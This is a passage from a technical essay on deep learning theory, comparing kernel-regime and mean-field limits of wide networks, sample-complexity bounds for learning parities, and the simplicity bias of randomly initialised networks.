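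This result gives Hebbar's exponential some independent support. Here the target's complexity is the number of bits needed to pick it out of its class, rather than a stipulated −log₂ p, and the amount of data needed still grows like 2 to the power of that number. A learner that tested all 4,060 candidates against the data would need only about a dozen examples to eliminate nearly all the wrong ones.

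The kernel can also do far worse than the bound allows. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no biases never learns a three-bit parity, however many examples it gets. A ReLU neuron with weighted input u outputs u/2 + |u|/2. The first term is linear in the input bits, and the second does not change if every bit flips. A three-bit parity is uncorrelated with every function of either kind, so its eigenvalue and learnability are zero. Adding biases or more layers removes this obstacle, but learnability still cannot exceed n/4,060.

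### How the published lower bounds compare

Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a sharper bound that covers every kernel. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the n functions K(·, x₁), …, K(·, xₙ), one for each training input. The labels determine the weights but not the functions. Whatever the target is, the prediction lies in the same space of at most n dimensions. This space can contain, on average, at most a fraction n/M of each of M uncorrelated targets. To guarantee an expected squared error of at most ε on every k-bit parity, the method needs

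n ≥ (1 − ε) × (b choose k).

For three of 30 bits and an error of 0.25, this is 3,045 examples. The inequality between error and learnability gives only 2,030, because it leaves out the wrong functions that the regression mixes into its prediction.

The bound holds even if the learner chooses its training inputs, provided it does so before seeing any labels. For example, suppose the learner chooses one input and the 30 others that differ from it in a single bit. The label changes only when one of the three relevant bits is flipped, so these 31 examples are enough to identify those bits. A fully connected kernel trained on the same examples still has a squared error of at least 0.99, compared with 1 for always answering zero.

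Counting dimensions gives no useful bound for the parity of all b bits, since there is only one such function. Simon and colleagues bound its learnability for fully connected kernels by using the order of the eigenvalues. If b is odd, the full parity's eigenvalue is no larger than that of any other parity on an odd number of bits. There are 2ᵇ⁻¹ parities on an odd number of bits, so the full parity's learnability is at most n/2ᵇ⁻¹. With 29 bits, a squared error of 0.25 requires at least 134 million examples. A function is hard for a kernel to learn when its eigenvalue is small, even if its description is short. The full parity has a very short program, and picking it out of its class takes no bits.

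Other bounds involve the number of features. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) studies models with N fixed features and weights of norm at most B, on a task that includes k-bit parities. Their loss is at least 1/2 − √N·B/(2ᵏ√2), so a small loss requires N or B to be exponential in k. This bound does not rule out a small loss for an infinitely wide network, which has unlimited features. The bounds on n still apply to it, because they do not depend on width.

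Other tasks produce similar results. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) studies addition modulo q, which has only q² possible questions. Any kernel that is unaffected by relabelling the numbers needs on the order of q² examples, a fixed fraction of all the questions, to do better than always answering zero. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) proves that kernels need on the order of (b choose 2ᴸ⁻¹) examples for targets built from L layers of simple functions, while suitably trained networks can learn these targets from a number of examples polynomial in b.

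### Repairing the toy model

The toy model gets the signs right because its random features are all different functions, and their errors cancel as the network widens. But at most 2ᵇ functions of b bits can be mutually uncorrelated, and a symmetric kernel may give thousands of them equal weight.

Suppose instead that the neurons compute only M different functions, all uncorrelated and equally common, and that the target is one of them. When n is much smaller than M, the regression gives each function a weight proportional to its overlap with the labels. The target has an overlap of n, so it contributes n/M to the output at a new input. Each other function has an overlap of about ±√n by chance, so it contributes about ±√n/M. Because their signs are random, these roughly M contributions add up to about √M × √n/M = √(n/M) in magnitude.

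The signal is therefore n/M and the noise √(n/M), which is much larger. Extra width no longer helps, because it only adds more copies of the same M functions. For larger n, setting all M eigenvalues equal in the formulas of Simon and colleagues gives a noise variance of (n/M)(1 − n/M). If the noise is roughly Gaussian, M = 4,060 gives these values:

| Training examples, n | Signal | Noise (standard deviation) | Correct signs on new inputs |
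|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 56% |
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 72% |
| 2,030 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 84% |
| 3,500 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 99% |

A kernel that weights all 4,060 parities equally therefore needs thousands of examples even to predict signs reliably. In Muthukumar and colleagues' terms, survival is n/M and contamination is √(n/M), so contamination dominates until n is close to M.

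A real fully connected kernel also has simpler eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues, and the target's accidental correlations with these add more noise. In the eight-bit case, training on one example raises the expected squared error on a two-bit parity from 1 to 1.14. Simon and colleagues show that for every eigenfunction with a small enough eigenvalue, the first few examples make the predictions worse than no data, because the regression wrongly fits them with simpler functions.

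### Kernels against finite networks on images

If fixed features were always this costly, finite networks should easily beat their infinite-width limits. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, tested this on CIFAR-10. Their fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons, and their convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, had eight layers of 512 channels. Some of the convolutional networks also used pooling, which averages each feature over all positions before the last layer. In the plain version of the experiment, with a small learning rate and no regularisation, test accuracy was as follows:

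| Architecture | Finite network | NTK | NNGP kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46–48% | 58% | 59% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57–61% | 67% | 67% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80–81% | 77% | 78% |

Two of the three kernels beat the corresponding finite networks, by about ten percentage points in the fully connected case. Most of that gap came from the networks' random initialisation. Averaging 64 trained fully connected networks raised their accuracy to 58%, and subtracting each network's initial output from its predictions raised it to 52–53%. The NNGP kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer, usually did at least as well as the NTK. Ignoring the other layers, as Hebbar does, therefore loses little accuracy on these images.

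The ranking changed when Lee and colleagues added standard training practices. With randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, a large learning rate, L2 regularisation and early stopping, fully connected networks reached 67–69% accuracy. The best fully connected kernel, which also used the altered copies, reached 62%. Convolutional networks without pooling reached 83–86%, compared with 73% for the corresponding kernel. Large learning rates and L2 regularisation both take a network out of the kernel regime, so part of this gain may come from features changing during training. The experiment does not separate that effect from better tuning.

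Convolutional networks have a more specific reason to do better at finite width. Without pooling, sharing filters across positions does not change the infinitely wide network's predictions. Lee and colleagues conjecture that a network benefits from the sharing only when it is far from the kernel regime. When they shifted the test images, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrower network with L2 regularisation lost much less accuracy.

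These results are from 2020 and come from one main dataset, with some checks on two others. In 2025, St-Arnaud and colleagues still described the same pattern, in which kernels often outperform finite networks but ordinary convolutional networks usually outperform kernels. The fully connected result is consistent with the parity bounds because the conservation law limits only the total over all functions, so a kernel can do well on a task if the target lies mostly in eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. Image classes evidently lie in such eigenfunctions much more than parities do.

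### Width without extra capacity

A wider network can represent more functions but adapts its features less, so comparing narrow and wide networks mixes these two effects. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, separate them by studying deep Gaussian processes, in which each unit in a layer is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. With suitable kernels, even a model one unit wide can approximate any function, so extra width adds no capacity.

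In a model with two layers, the first layer f₁ transforms the input and the second layer applies a kernel k₂ to the result. For a given f₁, the posterior mean has the form

α₁k₂(f₁(x₁), f₁(z)) + … + αₙk₂(f₁(xₙ), f₁(z)),

and the full prediction averages this over the transformations that remain plausible given the data. The labels thus influence which inputs count as similar. As the first layer widens, the value of k₂ averages over more and more independent units and becomes the same for almost every draw of f₁. The data then have nothing left to select, and the model becomes an ordinary Gaussian process with a fixed kernel.

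Pleiss and Cunningham illustrate this with noisy data from a step function. A model one unit wide learned to treat inputs on opposite sides of the step as unrelated, and fitted the jump. In the infinite-width limit, similarity depends only on the distance between two inputs, so the model smoothed out the jump. In their broader tests, deep Gaussian processes often performed best with a width of one or two.

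A similar pattern appeared in ordinary networks trained with L2 regularisation, although these need more neurons before they have enough capacity. On datasets of up to 1,000 examples with few input dimensions, the best networks had at most 16 hidden units. On CIFAR-10, the best width for sufficiently deep networks was about 500, and accuracy fell beyond that. Pleiss and Cunningham caution that the trend need not hold without L2 regularisation, when the trained network no longer has a clear Bayesian interpretation. Lee and colleagues found that fully connected networks generally improved with width on CIFAR-10. The posterior provably loses adaptability, but whether this lowers accuracy depends on the task and on how the network is trained.

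## The case that the scaling of the weights decides, and not the width

The kernel results above depend on dividing the sum of the neurons' outputs by √N, not just on infinite width. Under mean-field scaling, which divides by N, the exponential data requirement can disappear. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) proves a version of this claim for networks that learn by Bayesian conditioning.

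### How far the features must move

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of N units, with activations of typical size 1 and output weights that are +1 or −1 at random. To raise the output at some input by 1, training can change every activation by a small amount δ, up where the output weight is positive and down where it is negative. Together, these changes add Nδ to the output before scaling.

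Suppose each of the N activations changes by δ in the direction that raises the output. If the network divides by √N, the output rises by √N × δ, so δ = 1/√N is enough to raise it by 1. If the network divides by N, the output rises by only δ, so every activation has to change by 1.

| Width, N | Change per neuron, dividing by √N | Change per neuron, dividing by N | Typical initial output, dividing by √N | Typical initial output, dividing by N |
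|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

Training also changes the output weights, which produces part of the change in the network's output. This reduces the numbers in the table by a constant factor but does not change how they depend on N.

The Kempner Institute derives the same contrast for gradient descent in deep networks. If the output of a kernel-regime network of width N is multiplied by a constant α, the learning rate must be proportional to 1/α² to keep training stable, and each step changes the sum entering a hidden neuron by about 1/(α√N). This change vanishes as the network widens if α = 1, but stays the same size at every width if α = 1/√N. Setting α = 1/√N gives the maximal-update parameterisation, or μP, which extends mean-field scaling to deep networks and other architectures. The hidden layers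 keep their usual factor of 1/√N, and only the output layer gets an extra one.

The institute also compared the two rules on convolutional networks trained for a few epochs on CIFAR-10. Both series started from the same network of width 64, which trains identically under either rule. Widening this network raised the test loss under the NTK rule and lowered it under μP. Width alone cannot explain the difference, because it increased in both series, but slower training may explain part of it, since the networks trained for so few epochs.

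### Why the posterior changes the features

The output scaling also matters in Bayesian conditioning, which involves no learning rate. If the network divides by N, an untrained output has a standard deviation of about 1/√N, so a label of 1 lies about √N standard deviations from zero. Networks that fit the labels are then extremely rare under the prior, and the posterior concentrates on the most probable way of fitting them.

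There are two ways to fit the labels, and we can measure the cost of each by the negative logarithm of its prior probability. The network can have unusually large output weights, or its neurons can compute an unusual mixture of features. Dividing the output by N^((1+γ)/2) covers both scalings, with γ = 0 for √N and γ = 1 for N. For large N the total cost is approximately

cost = N^γ × ½ **t**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**t** + N × D.

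Here **t** is the list of labels, and **K** is the kernel matrix of the network's actual features, averaged over its neurons. D is the relative entropy between the new mixture of features and the one that random weights produce, so it is zero if the mixture does not change.

When γ is below 1, the second term grows faster with width. In a wide enough network, any fixed change in the features raises the second term by more than it lowers the first, so the features stay fixed and the network is a kernel method. At γ = 1, which Vaintrob and Hänni call the critical scaling, both terms grow in proportion to N, and the features change if that makes the labels sufficiently easier to fit. When γ is above 1, the entropy of the features becomes negligible and only the size of the weights matters.

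Hebbar's toy model shows how much difference this makes. Recall that a share p = 2⁻ᶜ of the neurons compute the right answer and the rest are coin flips. At γ = 1, the mixture with the lowest cost multiplies the prior probability of each feature by a factor proportional to

exp(a × overlap²/n),

where the overlap is the feature's overlap with the training labels, as before, and a depends on n and C. Typical random features, with overlaps of about √n, get a factor of about eᵃ. Perfect features, with an overlap of n, get eᵃⁿ, which grows exponentially with the number of examples and so offsets the exponentially small p.

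For C = 10 and n = 16, a is about 0.36. The share of perfect neurons rises from 0.1% to about 16%, and they supply roughly half of the fit. With frozen features, reaching that halfway point takes 1,023 examples. For C = 40, it takes roughly 65 examples, compared with 1.1 trillion with frozen features. Whether or not the features are frozen, the width is infinite and the initial features are the same, so only the output scaling differs. The calculation assumes an exact posterior and coin-flip features, so it does not give sample sizes for real networks.

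### The reduced entropy

Vaintrob and Hänni study fully connected networks of fixed depth whose inputs are b bits coded as ±1. The weights have independent Gaussian priors, the output is an average over the last hidden layer, and the target can be any function with values between −1 and 1. They measure the complexity of a target by its reduced entropy,

s(ε) = −(1/N) × log P(squared error ≤ ε), in the limit of large N.

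P is the probability that a random network approximates the target with a mean squared error of at most ε over all 2ᵇ inputs. It shrinks exponentially with the width N, roughly as e⁻ˢᴺ, where s is the rate of decrease per neuron. If s = 3, for example, a random network of width 1,000 is this accurate with a probability of about e⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

In the toy model, if only a share p of the neurons compute the target, their output weights must average 1/p, which gives a penalty of 1/(2p) per neuron. Raising the share to q reduces this penalty to 1/(2q), but adds another for the unusual mixture. For C = 10, the total penalty is lowest at a share of about 29%.

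| Complexity, C | Cost per neuron with frozen features | Cost per neuron if the features can change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 550 billion | 7.0 |

In a real network, the reduced entropy is finite for every target, because a network with about 2ᵇ hidden neurons can memorise the whole table of answers. But that only bounds s by a polynomial in 2ᵇ, and the theorem concerns targets for which s grows no faster than a polynomial in b.

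### The theorem

For a family of targets with growing b, Vaintrob and Hänni prove that these four statements are equivalent at any fixed depth:

- An infinitely wide network learns the target to small error from a number of examples polynomial in b.
- A network of some polynomial width does so from polynomially many examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target to small error.
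- The reduced entropy of the target is polynomial in b.

"Learns" here means that a network drawn from the posterior has a small expected error on new inputs. The infinitely wide network can still learn any target that a network of moderate size can represent, but it cannot learn targets that require more than polynomial width to compute.

The parity of all b bits separates this limit from the kernel regime. A network with about b hidden neurons can compute it from the number of bits that are set, so by the theorem polynomially many examples suffice, whereas a fully connected kernel needs exponentially many. For parities of three bits out of b, the kernel bound grows like b³, which is also polynomial, so the theorem is too coarse to show an advantage. It also gives no explicit number of examples for either task.

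### Cloning a small network into a wide one

One half of the proof shows that if a small network computes the target, the reduced entropy is low. It does this by copying each of the network's neurons many times.

Consider a hidden layer of width 2 that receives activations (0.5, 1) from another layer of width 2. Let the weights into its first neuron be (2, 1) and those into its second be (−1, 3). With the usual factor of 1/√2, and leaving out biases, the sums entering the two neurons are

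(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/√2 = 1.41 and (−1 × 0.5 + 3 × 1)/√2 = 1.77.

Now widen both layers to 4 by making two copies of each neuron. The incoming activations become (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1). Each copy of the first neuron gets the weights (2, 2, 1, 1)/√2, and each copy of the second gets (−1, −1, 3, 3)/√2. The layer's factor is now 1/√4, so the sum entering each copy of the first neuron is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/(√2 × √4) = 1.41,

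as before. The second neuron's copies also receive 1.77 again. The output does not change either, because the average over four neurons in identical pairs equals the average over the original two.

Copying a small network of width m multiplies its hidden weights by √(m/N), which keeps the sum of squared weights into each neuron the same. In the example, the sum is 2² + 1² = 5 before copying and (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/2 = 5 afterwards.

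A random network has zero probability of being an exact clone, so Vaintrob and Hänni allow a small tolerance ρ. They also fix only the combinations of weights that matter. In the example, a neuron has four incoming weights, two from each pair of copies, and only the sum for each pair must be right. The difference between the two weights in a pair has no effect when the copies' activations agree, so it can stay random.

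In general, at most b + m + 1 numbers per neuron need to be close to their targets, however large N is. Each adds about log(1/ρ) to the negative log-probability under the prior, plus a term that depends on the size of the original weights. The total per neuron is therefore polynomial in m and b. Random values in the remaining directions amplify small differences between copies from layer to layer, but a small enough ρ keeps the output error within bounds.

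### Subsampling a wide network

The other half of the proof starts from a wide network with low reduced entropy and builds a small network that computes almost the same function. In the mean-field limit, the neurons of a layer behave like independent draws from a single distribution that depends on the data.

Dmitry and Lauren, in *Mean field sequence*, illustrate this with a wide network trained on a task with two inputs. They then trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each combined with the finished network. The new neurons' weights formed the same clover-leaf pattern as the original ones, and a network built from the new neurons had a similar loss.

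If the output is an average over such draws, a random sample of the neurons should give nearly the same average, with an error of about 1/√N₀ for N₀ neurons. But this argument is not enough in a deep network, because the data could have changed the features slightly in a huge number of directions, and a small sample might not preserve all of these changes.

Vaintrob and Hänni deal with this by splitting the features in each layer according to the eigenfunctions of that layer's kernel after learning. Activations lie between −1 and 1, so the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, and at most 100 of them can be 0.01 or larger, even when b = 30 and there are about a billion eigenfunctions. In the proof, they treat eigenfunctions with eigenvalues above a cutoff λ₀ as "active" and the others as "lazy".

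For the active directions, the construction keeps a sample of actual neurons and chooses the weights between them to reproduce the learned features. For the lazy directions, it discards the wide network's values and draws new ones at random from the prior. The proof shows that, at every input, this replacement changes a neuron's average activation by at most √λ₀ × c, where c measures how strongly the loss depends on the lazy directions. Low reduced entropy keeps c polynomial.

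Setting the lazy part to zero would not work at γ = 1. The random contributions are too large to ignore, and because the neurons are nonlinear, removing noise from their inputs changes their average output. Above γ = 1, the lazy part is small enough to drop.

The resulting network has polynomial width and agrees with the wide one on all 2ᵇ inputs to any chosen accuracy, which is a stronger result than a similar average error. A small network can therefore also compute the function that the infinitely wide network has learned.

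### From a small network to a bound on examples

Having a small equivalent makes a wide network generalise. The set of networks with N₀ neurons and bounded weights is fixed before the data arrive. Once n is large compared with the number of weights in such a network, every member of the set has nearly the same error on the training examples as on new inputs. A wide network that fits the training examples and has an equivalent in this set must therefore also do well on new inputs.

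The learner is a posterior that weights each network by its prior probability times

exp(−N × η × training error),

where the training error is the mean squared error on the n examples and η does not depend on width. Suppose the prior cost of reaching a training error of 0.01 is s = 3 per neuron. The posterior's average training error is then at most 0.01 + s/η, or 0.02 if η = 300.

The factor N in this expression is essential. Fitting the labels lowers the prior log-probability by N × s, so with a fixed weight on the loss, a sufficiently wide network would stay close to the prior and output nearly zero everywhere. If the loss is interpreted as label noise, the assumed noise variance has to fall in proportion to 1/N.

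The theorem also requires η to be at most polynomial in b. It therefore does not cover guess and check, which corresponds to the limit of infinite η because it rejects every network that does not fit.

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, arrive at a related condition from the other direction. They measure how far a network's output aligns with the target, on a scale where 1 means full alignment, and ask how likely a random network is to reach a value near 1. For the posterior to favour such networks, the number of examples must be at least about

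n ≥ (2κ/k) × [−log P(alignment near 1)],

where κ is the assumed noise variance and k is the average squared error of random networks on the training labels. If the prior cost is 3 per neuron, κ = 0.01 and k = 1, a network of width 10,000 needs at least 600 examples, and one of width 100,000 needs 6,000. A fixed noise variance thus makes the requirement grow with width. The bound becomes trivial as κ goes to zero, although Rubin and colleagues conjecture that an effective noise level of order one should replace it in that case.

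Calculating the prior probability exactly is usually impractical, so Rubin and colleagues compare a few simple patterns and pick the one they estimate to be most probable. In these patterns, a layer keeps its random features, all its neurons respond more strongly to one feature, or a few neurons specialise in that feature. This is a heuristic, but they report that it predicts how the required sample size scales in several small architectures, including three-layer networks and attention heads.

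### Where the theorem does not apply

The proof assumes that the inputs are uniformly random bits and that the activation function is bounded, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks. It also relies on earlier work for the existence of the mean-field limit.

Depth is a more serious restriction. In the subsampling argument, each layer multiplies the error from the previous layer by a polynomial factor, so the exponents in the final bounds grow with the number of layers. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that the constants are practical, and for a network with dozens of layers the bounds are of little use for realistic amounts of data.

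The theorem covers polynomial width and infinite width, but not the finite widths between them. Covering those also requires a proof that averages over the network's neurons stay close to their limits on all inputs, which Vaintrob and Hänni leave to a companion paper.

The theorem bounds the number of examples needed, not the computing time, so it does not show that SGD or any other practical algorithm can sample from the posterior. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, networks of modest size and fixed depth can compute functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. The theorem applies to these functions too, so sampling from the posterior must sometimes take impractically long.

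### Few examples but long computation

Results on specific algorithms show the same gap. In *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2025) study targets that depend on only a few directions of the input. They train a mean-field network with one hidden layer, using gradient descent with added noise.

The number of examples this method needs grows almost linearly with the effective dimension of the data. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the effective dimension is the number of inputs, b. Earlier guarantees for gradient-based training typically required the number of examples to grow as a power of b, where the power depends on the target and can be large when the relevant directions are hard to detect individually. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues avoid this requirement, but the computation may grow exponentially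 with the effective dimension. This is because the network predicts well only when little noise is added, and the weights can then take exponentially long to leave a poor solution.

The computation becomes manageable if the inputs vary mostly in the directions that matter, because the effective dimension can then be much smaller than b. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also find conditions for polynomial running time when the weights are confined to a curved surface such as a sphere. Without such restrictions on the problem or the network, the guaranteed running time remains exponential.

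In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) find a similar difficulty in a different setting. A teacher network with one hidden layer generates the labels, and a student with the same architecture learns from them by Bayesian conditioning. The width is proportional to b and the number of examples to b², so there are about as many examples as weights.

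With few examples, the student learns only combinations of the teacher's weights. With more, its individual neurons begin to match the teacher's, starting with those that have the largest output weights. For some targets, however, the training algorithms that Barbier and colleagues tested either failed to find this better solution or needed time that grew exponentially with b. Their theory relies on methods from statistical physics and is not fully proven, and they describe the evidence that the better solution is hard to find as inconclusive for some targets.

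Their networks divide the output by √N, yet the features change. This is consistent with the kernel results, which hold the number of examples n fixed while the width N grows. In the cost formula with γ = 0, the first term can grow with n, while the second is proportional to N. When n is as large as the number of weights, better features can reduce the first term by more than they increase the second. The output scaling decides the behaviour in the infinite-width limit, but in a finite network the ratio of examples to width also matters.

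### How closely real networks follow the limits

A finite network does not belong to either limit. The width-64 network in the Kempner Institute's experiment was the starting point for both. Dmitry and Lauren therefore argue that it makes no sense to ask which regime a real model is in. We can only ask which limit better describes a particular behaviour.

Dmitry and Lauren regard handwritten digits as a task that a kernel describes fairly well, and modular addition as one that needs the mean-field limit. In known kernel regimes, networks only memorise the answers to modular addition. They report that Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived the distribution of weights in a mean-field network trained on this task, including the periodic features that make it generalise. The predictions closely matched experiments on wide finite networks trained by Bayesian sampling.

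Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran larger tests in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained image and language models of increasing width under μP and checked at what width further widening stopped making a difference. If networks of different widths behave alike, they are probably close to their common limit.

| Task | Training | Width at which behaviour became nearly constant |
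|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Four passes | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (encyclopedia text) | One pass | About 4,000 |

Practical models already used widths in these ranges. Besides reaching similar average losses, sufficiently wide networks gave similar predictions on individual test examples and had similar features and attention patterns. In the image networks, the distribution of the sums entering hidden neurons changed from Gaussian to clearly non-Gaussian during training, and the new shape was nearly the same at every large width. A kernel-regime limit cannot produce this change.

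Vyas and colleagues used the widest network they could train as a stand-in for infinite width, which is an important limitation of the comparison. On ImageNet and on language, narrower networks also drifted away from wider ones as training continued, so longer training requires more width to stay close to the infinite-width limit. When the networks saw the same data many times, the differences grew, and wider networks did not always perform better.

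Part of the performance difference between narrow and wide networks comes from the random initial weights, and averaging several networks removes that part. But in μP, an average of many narrow networks still performed worse than one wide network, so a wide network does more than average out this randomness. The remaining gap was larger on harder tasks, and at small widths it was much larger than the part that averaging removed.

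## The case that random networks favour simple functions

The arguments so far concern how many individual neurons compute a useful feature and whether training can change them. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and colleagues instead ask how often a whole network with random weights computes each possible function. They find that simple functions come up far more often than complex ones. They argue that this bias mostly carries over to trained networks, and that this explains why networks with far more weights than data points can still generalise.

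A single neuron shows why random weights favour some functions. Suppose it has two inputs x₁ and x₂, coded as ±1, and outputs the sign of w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the three weights are independent standard Gaussians. If |w₀| > |w₁| + |w₂|, the output is constant. If |w₁| exceeds the sum of the other two absolute values, the output copies or flips the first bit, and if |w₂| does, it copies or flips the second. Each of these six functions has a prior probability of 10.8%. In all other cases, the neuron computes one of eight functions such as AND and OR, each with a probability of 4.4%. The two remaining functions of two bits are the parities, which a single neuron cannot compute.

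Every function the neuron can compute corresponds to a region of weight space, and the simplest functions have the largest regions. The differences in size become enormous in deep networks.

### The bound and the measure of complexity

The main study of this effect is by Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. It builds on a 2018 finding by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, that the prior of ReLU networks on functions of a few bits obeys roughly

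P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + c).

K(f) is the complexity of f in bits (not a kernel), and a and c are constants. If a = 1, adding 10 bits of complexity lowers the upper bound on a function's probability by a factor of 1,024. The formula limits the probability of complex functions but does not guarantee that every simple function is probable. Its form comes from the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory, which relates the probability of an output to the length of its shortest program. Similar bounds hold for many input-output maps besides neural networks.

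Hebbar's C = −log₂ p makes rare features complex by definition. Here the complexity measure K does not depend on the network, so its link to probability is an empirical finding.

Kolmogorov complexity would be the ideal choice for K, but no computer can calculate it. Mingard and colleagues instead use a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind common file compressors. They list the function's outputs for all 2ᵇ inputs, taken in numerical order, to get a string of 2ᵇ bits. They then cut the string from left to right into pieces, each the shortest that has not occurred before. A repetitive string needs few pieces, so it counts as simple.

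With b = 4, for example, the function that copies the last input bit gives the string 0101010101010101. This needs three pieces: 0, 1, and the rest, which repeats what came before. The parity of all four bits gives 0110100110010110, which needs seven pieces: 0, 1, 10, 100, 1100, 1011 and 0. Parity has a very short program, so on short strings like these, a function's Lempel-Ziv complexity can be high even when its Kolmogorov complexity is much lower.

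### Experiments with seven bits

Mingard and colleagues studied Boolean functions of b = 7 bits. These have 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. The network they used was fully connected, with 10 layers of width 40 and tanh nonlinearities, and can provably compute all of these functions. They drew random weights 10⁸ times and counted how often each function appeared. Direct counting only detects functions with probabilities above about 10⁻⁸, so the vast majority never appear in the sample.

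Previous work had found a simplicity bias but could not vary it, which left open whether some other property of networks makes them generalise. In tanh networks, the bias can be varied by changing σ, the standard deviation of the weights before the usual division by the square root of the layer's width. A large σ drives even similar inputs apart as depth increases, so a deep network's output changes erratically from one input to the next. Physicists call this regime chaotic and the regime at small σ ordered.

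In infinitely deep tanh networks, the change occurs at σ = 1, but with 10 layers it is more gradual. According to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Communications* published with the study, the distribution over complexity is much the same for all σ up to 1 and starts to shift noticeably at about 1.5. The main comparison is between σ = 1 and σ = 8. At σ = 1, the prior resembles that of ReLU networks, whose bias barely changes with σ.

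Mingard and colleagues then trained networks from both starting distributions on n = 64 of the 128 inputs, using a variant of SGD, until each network labelled every training input correctly. They tested each network on the other 64 inputs and repeated this from 1,000 random initialisations. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs.

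On simple targets, the σ = 1 networks made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 networks. The function that the σ = 1 networks found most often was typically simpler than the target, whereas the σ = 8 networks typically found functions more complex than the target. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. A learner that does well on some targets must do badly on others, because no learner can beat chance when averaged over all possible targets.

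Raising σ changes more than the simplicity bias, so the comparison needs a control. ReLU networks provide one because raising σ barely changes their bias. In tests described in the peer review file, ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification, still generalised well at large σ, as the simplicity account predicts. With squared error, however, they generalised worse. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the initial outputs, which matters more when the labels are numerical targets. The seven-bit comparison used cross-entropy, so this problem probably does not explain its result. But the squared-error tests show that σ can affect generalisation other than through the prior over functions.

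### Why a strong preference may still be too weak

Even the σ = 8 networks strongly favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is 2⁻¹²⁸, so each of the simplest functions still has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The reason is that there are so many complex functions. The number of strings of a fixed length with complexity K grows roughly like 2ᴷ. Louis explains in Oxford Physics' *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor* that, as a result, half of all strings can be compressed by at most one bit, and three quarters by at most two. Almost every function is therefore close to the maximum complexity.

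To find how likely a random network is to compute some function of complexity K, we have to multiply the probability of one such function by the number of them. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−aK), this gives

P(K) ∝ 2ᴷ × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

If a = 1, the two factors cancel, so every level of complexity is equally likely. If a is less than 1, complex functions together have most of the probability, although each one is very improbable. The table compares functions that differ by 100 bits of complexity.

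| a | How much less probable one complex function is than one simple function | How much more probable the complex functions are as a group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³⁰ times | Equally probable |
| 0.8 | 10²⁴ times | 1 million times |
| 0.5 | 10¹⁵ times | 10¹⁵ times |

In the experiments, P(K) was nearly flat at σ = 1 and heavily concentrated on complex functions at σ = 8. A preference for simplicity therefore has to be strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. If the preference were too strong, the network would have trouble learning complex functions, but Mingard and colleagues found no way to strengthen it much beyond a = 1.

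They also tested this explanation by discarding every solution above a maximum complexity K, using n = 100 training inputs. When K was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the data, and all of them did best when the two were equal. As K rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to K. A classical bound on the error predicts this growth, because the bound is proportional to the logarithm of the number of allowed functions, which grows like 2ᴷ.

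Allowing more complex solutions hardly changed the error of the σ = 1 networks, because they already avoided such solutions. In 10,000 samples, the σ = 1 networks found no solutions with a complexity above about 70, and the σ = 8 networks found none below about 70.

### Predicting the complexity of trained networks

If training inherits the prior, it should be possible to predict what SGD finds without running it. Let ε(f) be the share of all inputs on which f gives the wrong label. The probability that f fits n randomly chosen examples is about (1 − ε(f))ⁿ, so by Bayes' rule the posterior, averaged over training sets, is approximately

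P(f | data) ∝ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))ⁿ.

A function that is wrong on 5 of the 128 inputs fits 64 examples with a probability of about 8% by this formula, and one that is wrong on 32 inputs does so with a probability of about 10⁻⁸. (The formula treats the examples as independent draws. If the 64 inputs are all different, the first figure is about 3%.)

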